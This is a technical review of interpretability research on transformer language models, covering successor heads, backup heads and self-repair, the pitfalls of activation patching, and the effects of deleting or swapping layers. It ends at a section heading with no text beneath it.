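A single matrix has to turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "March" into "April" and "5" into "6". A shared number code would let it do this with fewer rules than one for each pair. If the vectors for "5", "fifth" and "May" all contain the same direction for 5, the matrix needs only one rule that uses this direction to make words for 6 more likely. The rest of each vector can determine whether the output is a numeral, an ordinal or a month.

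In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found such a code in the output of the first MLP block. It consists of ten directions, which they call mod-10 features because each one stands for a remainder after division by 10, or in other words a last digit. The direction for 5 is present in "5", "15" and "25" alike. They recovered the features in three ways:

- A sparse autoencoder produced features that each respond to numbers with the same last digit.
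- A linear probe learned to read the last digit of numbers and then gave the right digit for 94 of 102 tokens from other series.
- Some single neurons in the first MLP block respond to numbers with a particular last digit.

The probe is the best evidence for a shared code because it was trained only on numbers. A probe that had memorised where each numeral lies would not be expected to do well on ordinals or months. Guessing would give the right digit for about 10 of the 102 tokens.

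### Changing "fifth" into "seventh"

A successful probe doesn't show that the head uses the digit. Gould and colleagues tested this by changing the digit in a token's vector and leaving the rest alone. If $f_n$ is the feature for the digit $n$, they would take the vector for "fifth" and compute

$$\mathrm{MLP}_1(e_{\text{fifth}})-f_5+f_7$$

The result should stand for "seventh", because it still contains the part that marks the word as an ordinal. When the head receives this vector, it favours "eighth", adding one to the new digit and keeping the type of word.

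In this test, when the new digit was larger than the old one, the head gave the expected item in 89% of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. It failed on days and letters, and also when the new digit was smaller than the old one.

The success rate for months is well above the one in twelve expected from guessing, so the digit has a causal role there. The rate is still far below the probe's 92% success rate across the other series. Part of the gap may come from the numbering, since November shares a last digit with January, and December with February. The failures on days and letters matter more for the general claim, because they show that the mod-10 features explain only some of the series that a successor head continues. The head can give the right next letter without using the digit in the letter's vector.

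### A bias towards larger numbers

Gould and colleagues link the downward failures to a bias in the head. Even leaving aside the next item, the head raises the logits of items above the current one more than those of items below it.

This bias towards larger numbers probably helps in normal use. The last digit alone can't distinguish "36" from "26" or "6" as the successor of "35", and the bias rules out the lower two. However, it interferes when one lowers the digit. If one replaces the 5 in "35" with a 3, the head should favour "34", but the bias favours "44", which has the same last digit and is larger than 35. Replacing the 5 with a 7 causes no such conflict, because "38" has the right last digit and is also above 35.

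The head therefore combines at least two signals, one for the last digit and one for rough size. Changing the digit leaves the size signal unchanged, so the edited vector does not quite match that of any actual number. An experiment that changed both signals would show whether this mismatch fully explains the downward failures.

### Base-10 addition with months and weekdays

A later study of another model supports the idea that months share a number code with numerals. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle and could instead move six steps around it.

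They showed this by patching part of the residual stream at layer 18. When they copied the state from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model answered that sum with 14. Across all the month questions, this produced the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Patching in the other direction, from 6 + 8 to a month question, made the model answer "February". The patched state could give the right sum even when the model got the month question wrong. For example, the model couldn't say which month comes twenty months after October, but the patched state still gave 30. Across all the month questions it got wrong, the sum was right in 63% of interventions, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

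Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18, about 0.2% of that block. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the block to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups whose activations repeat as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A period of 10 corresponds to the last digit, as in the mod-10 features. Periods of 2 and 5 together carry the same information. For example, an even number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 must end in 4.

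Two of the neurons track only whether the sum is odd or even. Removing just these two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, which suggests that the shorter periods help the model separate adjacent answers.

The same neurons were active for weekdays and hours. Weekdays therefore have a usable number code in Llama's middle layers, although changing the digit failed for weekdays in Pythia-1.4B. The two models may differ, or the code for weekdays may form only after the first MLP block. Feucht and colleagues did not test successor heads, so their result supports the shared code but not the role of the heads. It also places the addition in an MLP block, so it is unclear how much successor heads contribute when a model continues a series.

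### The head and the MLP block after it

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found successor heads independently while looking for the complete circuit behind series of numerals, number words and months. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts in which three people are born in February, March and April and the model must give the month for a fourth. They measured performance as the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last item shown. They then removed parts of the model one by one, replacing each part's output with its average over prompts with a scrambled series, and kept the parts whose removal hurt performance.

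The heads in the table are numbered by layer and position, counting from 0, so head 9.1 is in the tenth layer. The figures show how much performance fell when the researchers removed one head from the circuit.

| Head | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4.4 | Detects items in order | −33% | −34% | −73% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9.1 | Successor head | −35% | −28% | −43% |
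| Llama-2-7B, 5.25 | Detects items in order | −29% | −21% | −13% |
| Llama-2-7B, 20.17 | Successor head | −57% | −40% | −27% |

Head 4.4 shows why a successor head can't continue a series alone. Given months in order and numbers in random order, it linked the months to each other but didn't link the numbers to each other. Some part of the model has to recognise that the items are in ascending order, since "born in April" by itself gives no reason to predict May.

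Lan and colleagues also doubt that head 9.1 finds the next item. Using the logit lens, they found that for most prompts the right answer became the top prediction only after the MLP block in the same layer. Removing that block reduced performance by more than 90%. They conclude that the block does most of the calculation and that the head may only boost the answer or act as a backup.

The evidence is also compatible with a larger role for the head. In GPT-2, head 9.1 adds its output to the residual stream just before this MLP block reads it. The head could supply "May", and the block could amplify it until it overtakes "April". The logit lens would then show the same late switch from "April" to "May". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives this some support. It describes features in the attention output of layer 9, before the MLP block, that are active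 in series of numbers, dates and letters. They seem to draw on the previous items and, judging by the tokens they promote most, to boost the next one. A more direct test would be to patch head 9.1's output from one series into another and check whether the answer changes to match.

In Llama-2-7B, the label also depends heavily on the definition. Lan and colleagues use their own successor score, which measures how often the next item is among the head's top five tokens. Head 9.1 scores about 87% on the numerals from 1 to 97, while head 20.17 scores only 33%. A fixed threshold of 50% would exclude head 20.17, even though the average for the model's 1,024 heads is 0.46% and removing this head does considerable damage.

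In another experiment, removing all the heads in a circuit for one kind of series made Llama-2-7B fail on 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20% to 33% when random heads were removed. Counting and arithmetic probably share some parts. But the circuits have 80 to 100 parts each, so we can't tell from this result whether the successor head is one of the shared parts.

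### What a successor head does in ordinary text

Lists of weekdays are rare in most writing, so Gould and colleagues also examined what a successor head in Pythia-1.4B contributes on ordinary text. They grouped the cases in which the head lowered the model's loss according to what it was doing. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction. The head also helps complete acronyms, as when a text gives the name "World Health Organization" and then its abbreviation.

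This head is polysemantic, and its OV matrix can do two unrelated jobs because it is linear: it transforms the different parts of a vector separately and adds up the results. If the directions that mark a number barely overlap with those that carry a word's first letter, the matrix can turn a number into the next number and a first letter into a letter of the acronym. The token the head attends to determines which job has an effect, so the head needs no separate switch. The QK matrix only has to direct attention to numbers in one context and to capitalised words in another.

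The name "successor head" therefore describes a little over a third of the head's measured benefit. Someone who found the head through its successor score alone would not know about the acronyms, because none of the eight series contains any.

Each behaviour's share depends on the texts used, because the measure weights behaviours by how often they occur and how much they lower the loss. A collection with many recipes and instruction manuals would probably increase the share of succession, because these texts contain many numbered lists.

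Numbered lists provide the clearest evidence that the head matters outside artificial series. For the model to predict "4" after the text of item 3, the head must attend back past a whole line of unrelated words to the last number. Gould and colleagues tested 64 such lists, and in every one, ablating the head made the model worse at predicting the next number. However, the test covers only one head in one model, and only the type of text on which a successor head should be most useful.

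### Three models that continue the same series

If successor heads recur across models, a researcher might hope to find them by their typical behaviour, without analysing each model's weights. In a bare series such as "Monday Tuesday Wednesday", the last token is the item that needs a successor, so a successor head should attend from that token to itself. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) used this attention pattern to search for successor heads in three models with about a billion active parameters.

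Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits each MLP block into 64 smaller ones and uses only eight of them for each token. All three models predicted the next item about equally well on 118 five-item series of days, months, ordinals and numbers. Xu ranked every head by how much the last token attends to itself compared with other positions, and took the top five in each model.

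The top head gave 98% of its attention to the current item in OLMo and 95% in OLMoE, as expected. In Pythia, the top head gave only 7% to the current item and 91% to the one before, so it behaves more like a previous-token head. The search still selected it because 7% is high compared with the remaining 2%, which was spread over the other positions.

Xu then removed the five heads by mean ablation. As a control, he removed five random heads from the same layers and repeated this with ten random draws. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

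| Model | Intact accuracy | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38.1 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −80.5 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |
| OLMoE | 76.3% | −1.7 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

Removing five selected heads leaves OLMo unable to continue any of the series, but this is weak evidence that those heads are special. All five are in the first layer, where removing any five heads does great damage, and removing them is only about 1.3 standard deviations worse than the average for the random controls. In Pythia the difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, and removing one of the ten random sets lowered accuracy by 73 points, far more than removing the selected heads did. In OLMoE, the heads with the right attention pattern hardly matter.

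Removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 57.6 points in OLMoE and by 28.0 in Pythia. Xu considers this a more reliable causal result for OLMoE than the test of the selected heads, because the previous-token heads aren't concentrated in the first layer. Their importance fits Lan and colleagues' circuit, in which other heads must detect that items such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" are in order before the model predicts "Thursday".

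Xu ran the same kind of test on three other tasks, such as completing a range of years with a later year. In OLMoE, the previous-token heads also had the largest effect on two of these tasks. He suggests that mixture-of-experts models rely on these heads for many abilities, perhaps because they need a stable way to pass information between positions. He acknowledges that this is only a hypothesis, since he tested one such model. Each model also comes from a single training run, so the differences may be partly due to chance in training rather than architecture.

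These results do not refute the original finding, because Xu did not compute the successor score. The circuit that Gould and colleagues describe runs through the first MLP block, but the heads Xu selected in OLMo are in the first layer and run before that block, so they can't implement the circuit. They may attend to the current item for another reason, such as preparing the token for later layers. A true successor head could exist deeper in the model, and the search would have missed it if other heads attended more strongly to the current token.

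The comparison does show that an attention pattern is a poor way to identify a successor head, because the pattern reflects the QK matrix, while the OV matrix produces the step from one item to the next. The pattern also depends on the format of the prompt. In a numbered list, or in a sentence about birthdays, the same head would attend to an earlier position instead of its own. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models learn to count, avoids this confusion by calling heads with this pattern "successor-like" and stating that the term describes only where they attend.

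Gould and colleagues' score has the opposite weakness, since it tests the OV matrix and ignores attention. Computing the score for every head in Xu's three models and then ablating the highest-scoring ones would combine the two approaches. If those heads were outside the first layer, the random controls would also do far less damage, making a real effect easier to see.

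## Backup heads: why removing a part can mislead

Much of the evidence about attention heads comes from ablation, which can mislead if other parts of the model make up for the missing head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the best-known case while working out how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object.

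### How GPT-2 Small arrives at "Mary"

Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases, with an average lead of 3.56. Later studies report worse results. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, and Xu found a preference for the right name on only 57% of his prompts, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Xu picked names that are single tokens for three other models. GPT-2's tokeniser may split some of them, which might explain his low figure.

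The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. It detects that "John" occurs twice and outputs the other name.

| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Mark "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Record where "John" first occurred |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Record the same position by another route |
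| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |

The induction heads have their usual attention pattern, but here they signal to later heads that "John" is a repeat, rather than predicting "went" again as they normally would.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits with path patching. They replaced what one head sends directly to another part with that head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, had the largest positive effect on the right name's lead. These heads, called name movers, give the right name 59% of their attention on average. Their OV matrices also copy names in general, putting the attended name among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average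 head.

The S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that altered one signal or both, and the lead was roughly

$$2.31\,s_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the names are random. The position of "John" therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals reversed, the measured lead was −3.16, so the model favoured "John".

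If the circuit relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With a similar sentence about John, the error rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the account, because the account predicted errors on prompts that weren't used to find the circuit.

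### Removing the name movers

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers by mean ablation, the lead fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer.

They then repeated the path patching and found that other heads now contributed to the answer. They chose the eight with the largest effects that had no other role in the circuit and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and the last two mostly attend to "John". The cut-off for including a head was arbitrary, so eight is not a precise count.

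Two more heads, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, normally lower the logit of "Mary". After the ablation, 11.10 lowered it less and 10.7 raised it.

In the earlier example with "Dublin" and "Paris", a head added 2.0 to Dublin's lead and an MLP block added 1.0, for a probability of 0.95. Without the head, the probability should fall to 0.73. But if other parts add another 1.5 once the head is gone, the lead is 2.5 and the probability falls only to 0.92. A researcher who saw that small drop might leave the head out of an explanation of the prediction, even though it contributed most of the original lead.

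Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this compensation as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\,\text{logit}-\Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

where $\Delta$ means the change caused by the ablation. Applied to Dublin's lead, this gives −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5.

### How much other models compensate

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup behaviour. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which favours networks with spare parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. The model was a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, tested on 1,209 factual prompts.

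McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect on the logits was smaller than the layer's direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the ablation also disrupts later layers. In the examples they show, a later attention layer compensated for part of the loss while most of the others hardly changed. In the middle of the model, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect was also a poor guide, because ablating early layers had large total effects even though these layers had almost no direct effect.

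Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda removed single heads. They also used ordinary text, with a million tokens for most of the smaller models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. For some heads, such as one in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, the direct effect was substantial but had no clear relation to the effect of ablation. Multiplying an ablation result by a standard factor therefore can't correct it.

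### Replacement and cancellation

McGrath and colleagues describe two ways a model can compensate for a removed part. In the first, another part does the removed part's job. In the second, which they call erasure, later MLP blocks that normally suppress the leading answer suppress it less when an attention layer stops supporting it.

Suppose that in the Dublin example the MLP block's 1.0 is the sum of 2.5 from some neurons and −1.5 from others that react to the head. Removing the head also removes the −1.5, which leaves a lead of 2.5, the same as with a backup. In this case the ablation correctly measures the head's net contribution as 0.5, and the direct effect of 2.0 overstates it. A small ablation effect can therefore mean either that the head matters and has a substitute, or that the model was already cancelling most of what the head wrote.

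Researchers can tell the two apart by checking whether the compensating parts worked against the answer before the ablation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) did this for the name movers in *Copy Suppression*. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation among later heads, and the rest came from heads that had not strongly opposed "Mary".

McDougall and colleagues also explain what the negative heads do. When the model is about to predict a word that appeared earlier in the text, head 10.7 attends to that earlier word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes "love" less likely. When the researchers removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary text remained. If the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the head suppresses that name less, so this form of self-repair needs no special backup mechanism.

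The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers lets the backup heads copy it instead. The "Mary" direction in the name movers' output doesn't seem to cause this drop in attention. Removing that direction from the backup heads' input changed most of them very little, and McDougall and colleagues did not identify the signal that does cause the drop.

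In Chinchilla, attention did more to replace a removed layer's output when that layer was early in the model. By layer 23, almost all the compensation came from MLP blocks erasing less than they normally do. Ablation may therefore be less misleading there than the 70% figure suggests, because the model was already cancelling much of the layer's output.

When a single head is removed, much of the MLP compensation comes from a few neurons. Rushing and Nanda studied the last MLP block of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons. In over 40% of the cases they examined, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Which neurons help depends on the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

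### Compensation from normalisation

Some self-repair comes from arithmetic alone. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. $S$ falls to $S'$, and all the remaining contributions grow. For a head with nothing after it except this step, Rushing and Nanda derive

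$$\Delta\,\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the self-repair. In both places they treat it as a rough estimate. The size of the effect also depends on the form of ablation. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the remaining contributions grew in 91% of cases under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

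Normalisation has less effect on a lead between two names. With a lead of 3.0 instead of the logit of 15, the first term would be only 0.06. Wang and colleagues measured the lead, so normalisation is unlikely to explain most of what happened to the name movers.

### Why models have spare parts

Backup heads seem wasteful, since users of a language model don't remove its heads. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break parts of the network, which would favor having backups.

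Rushing and Nanda prefer the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer corrects the errors that remain in the residual stream's draft of the answer. If a name mover is missing, the stream still lacks the name, and the next head that can supply it does so. Backup heads move names on other kinds of text. They also start doing so on these sentences when researchers give them the residual stream that the name movers would have received. This supports the idea that both kinds of head respond to the same signal, and that the backup heads normally receive it only after the name movers have supplied the name.

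Rushing and Nanda mention, only as an informal observation, that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. If this is right, self-repair is a less likely reason for the small effects that Yin and Steinhardt saw when they removed models' induction heads and tested the models on few-shot tasks.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report that layers often partly cancel the previous layer's change even when nothing has been removed from the model. They compared the directions in which neighbouring layers change the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the changes typically had a cosine similarity of about −0.2, and sometimes −0.4. If two changes are equally long, −0.2 means that the second layer undoes a fifth of the first layer's change. Layers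 further apart did not show this opposition.

When Patrawala and colleagues made a layer's output larger, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing output instead. This shows that the second layer responds to the first, although it might compensate for a missing layer through a different mechanism than it normally uses. The researchers suggest that a layer adds several possible features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this. Neither GPT-2 nor Microsoft's Phi models showed the pattern, so it can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

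### Partial remedies for self-repair

Path patching avoids part of the problem because it measures a head's direct effect while holding the other heads fixed. But it can't show whether the model has a substitute for that head, and it misses the head's effects through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore searched again after removing the name movers and found the backups. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or keeping the normalisation fixed during the ablation. This removes only the compensation that comes from rescaling.

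They also argue that self-repair is a smaller problem if the aim is only to decide which heads belong to a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the others, so they stay near the top of the ranking even when their importance is greatly underestimated. Borderline heads can still be misclassified, and the compensation is sometimes almost complete, as with the name movers.

### Noise, swapped names and the choice of measure

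Activation patching avoids empty or average outputs, but its results depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of doing this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. One adds noise to the embedding of a key token, as in causal tracing. The other swaps the token for a similar one, so that "John gave a drink to" becomes "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer changes to "John".

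They patched the heads of GPT-2 Small one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The table shows how many of the known heads they detected when they measured the probability of the right name.

| Heads | Swapped names | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
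| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method finds six of the 13 heads, but not the same six. Noise also makes head 0.10 look harmful, although the head helps the model notice the repeated name. This is probably because the head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly, which disrupts its normal attention.

The same comparison affects the evidence on factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, noise gives a clear peak in the middle MLP blocks, around layer 16. When subjects were swapped instead, on 145 pairs of prompts, the peak was two to five times lower and no longer stood out. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the original peak is an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper result. But the strength of the evidence for the middle layers depends partly on using noise.

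They recommend swapping, because it gives the model a normal sentence, and measuring the lead in logits, because probability can miss parts that lower the right answer's score. With both changes, the search found both negative name movers but still only one of the three name movers. Better settings remove some errors, but single-head patching is still not a reliable way to find a whole circuit, which required path patching and a good deal of inspection by hand.

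### Patching a direction the model does not use

Researchers sometimes patch a single direction of a state to show that the direction holds one piece of information. The patch can succeed even if the model never uses that direction. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is 1 on the Ireland prompt and −1 on the France prompt, but no later part reads it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but a later part would push towards "Dublin" if it became positive. The model gets its answer from somewhere else.

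Now take the direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and patch it from the Ireland state $s=(1,0)$ into the France state $h=(-1,0)$:

$$h+\big((s-h)\cdot v\big)\,v=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the model moves towards "Dublin". The patch has only switched on a path that is dormant in normal use, which makes the direction seem to hold the country. Copying the whole state would have had no effect, because the second coordinate would have stayed at 0.

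*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described this illusion and reported cases of it in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. The paper also connected it to rank-one edits such as ROME, which would help explain why an edit can work in a layer that tracing does not pick out. One remedy is to split the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that does not, and to patch only the first. In the example, this means patching only the second coordinate, which is the same on both prompts, so the effect disappears.

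Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations most researchers would accept. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The arithmetic above still holds, but it remains unclear how often real models behave like that. Researchers should therefore be suspicious when a patch along one direction works much better than copying the whole state, and they would need further evidence that the model uses the direction in normal runs.

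### Different circuits that pass the same tests

Even accurate measurements may not pick out a single circuit. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages, and it kept 87% of the model's lead, falling short by 0.46. A simpler version without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others had only half as many heads but fell short by just 0.1. The simpler circuit came closer to the model despite its known gaps, probably because it left out the negative heads, which lower the lead.

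Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If $F$ is the average lead, $M$ the whole model and $C$ the circuit, then for every set of heads $K$ within the circuit,

$$\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert$$

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should suffer equally from the same damage. Suppose a model has two separate routes to "Mary" and a researcher has found only one. Removing that route ruins the circuit but not the model, which reveals that something is missing.

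The simpler circuit failed the test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. The full circuit passed, but a search for the most damaging sets found some for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The search found equally large gaps for the simpler circuit. Nobody can try every subset of 26 heads, so whether a circuit passes also depends on how thoroughly one searches for failures.

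In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on logical functions that were small enough to enumerate the possible explanations. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several interpretations that fitted the same circuit. These networks are very different from language models, but the result shows that the usual criteria for judging explanations don't guarantee a unique answer, even when the search is exhaustive.

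Differences between models add to the difficulty. Xu took three larger models and removed heads whose attention patterns matched those in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The table shows how much accuracy on the indirect-object task changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Intact accuracy | Previous-token | Name mover | S-inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −17 | −32 |
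| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −18 | +1 |

A different kind of head matters most in each model. Some of these heads may be mislabeled, because attention patterns can be misleading, as they were for successor heads. The apparent effect of removing heads also depends on the measure used. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads hardly changed accuracy but cut the correct name's lead from 3.95 to 0.95.

Pythia shows the risk of testing one group of heads at a time. Removing the heads with the name-mover pattern improved its accuracy slightly, which would normally count as evidence that they are unnecessary. But when Xu removed them together with the S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model favored the wrong name.

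## What happens when whole layers are removed or swapped

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that removing a layer often does little damage unless it is near the start or end of the model, even though each layer holds dozens of heads and thousands of neurons. They used this and other evidence to propose that layers at different depths do different kinds of work. Others have suggested that models make poor use of their later layers. But a layer that a model can do without on one test may be essential on another, and arithmetic is one example.

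### Deleting one layer or swapping two

When researchers delete a layer, the residual stream passes unchanged to the next one. Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. In a second experiment, they ran two neighbouring layers in reverse order. They then checked how often the altered model's top prediction matched the original's on ordinary text.

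When a layer was removed or swapped, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy on the top prediction. That range can't include the first layer, because removing or moving it was catastrophic in every model, spreading the predictions over a great many tokens rather than collapsing them onto one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. For the layers in between, swapping did less harm than deleting.

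*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had reported an even sharper contrast, with only the very first layer being crucial and the deletion of any other hardly raising perplexity. The experiment copied a 2016 study of ResNets, which are image-recognition networks with residual connections. ResNets also survive the loss of a layer, but similar networks without such connections do not.

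A little algebra shows why the connections help. Let $f$ and $g$ be what two successive layers add to the stream $h$.

| Version | Stream after both layers |
|---|---|
| Normal | $h+f(h)+g(h+f(h))$ |
| Swapped | $h+g(h)+f(h+g(h))$ |
| First layer deleted | $h+g(h)$ |

If each layer adds nearly the same vector whether or not the other has run, swapping the two layers changes the result only slightly. Deleting $f$ still removes $f(h)$, but the input to $g$ stays close to its usual value. Without residual connections, $g$ would normally receive $f(h)$ alone, and deleting $f$ would give it a completely different input.

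The first layer is an exception because later layers rarely receive raw embeddings as input. Lad and colleagues treat it as an extension of the embedding, which the model needs for every prompt.

Self-repair may help the middle layers tolerate deletion. But the corrections between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found can't be the general explanation, because GPT-2 tolerates deletion without them.

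### Four proposed stages

According to Lad and colleagues, early layers join word pieces, middle layers build features, later layers turn the features into candidate next tokens, and the last layers sharpen the choice. They looked for signs of these stages in 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also found blocks of nearby layers with similar states, as one would expect if neighbouring layers did similar work.

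The paper says that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls the account a hypothesis. That seems right because the evidence is much better for some stages than for others.

### How early layers turn word pieces into words

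The evidence is strongest for the first stage. A tokeniser may cut "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", none of which has the meaning of the whole word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-2-7B puts such words back together at their last token.

The researchers first mixed pieces of real words to make nonwords, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier on the state at the last token distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. On the second-to-last token of longer words, its accuracy was only 61%, so the signal depends on the word being complete, not just on pieces that often occur together.

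Next, they split words that normally form a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the state at the last piece with the model's input embeddings, a variant of the logit lens. The closest embedding was the original word's in more than 80% of cases around layer 15, and in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. For misspelled words, the match rate peaked at about 40%.

Words that always take several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's state into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state worked.

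A state that merely listed the pieces might also pass this test, but *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that explanation. In the early layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the state at the last token of a word or name loses information about the individual tokens. This would make sense if the state had come to represent the whole word or name. A neuron for a particular person would also need such a representation to respond to a full name.

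Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention gathers information from a word's tokens and MLP blocks then supply the whole word. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a multi-token word attends more to the preceding tokens than a single-token word does, and in later layers it attends less. For 85% of words, they found an MLP output that promoted the whole word before that word became readable in the residual stream.

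Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the division of labour with activation patching. They conclude that Llama-2-7B joins the pieces of English words in layer 1, where attention brings a signal from the earlier pieces and the MLP block combines it with the last piece. This is earlier than the layers where Kaplan and colleagues could read the word. The two results are compatible if the pieces combine in layer 1 and later layers convert the result into a form the readout can detect.

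In larger-scale measurements, Lad and colleagues found that attention heads in early layers concentrate on nearby tokens and become less local with depth. One head in Pythia 2.8B attends from the end of a multi-token word to its earlier pieces. But local attention also serves other purposes, such as marking the previous token for an induction head, so it is weaker evidence than the patching.

### Features in the middle layers

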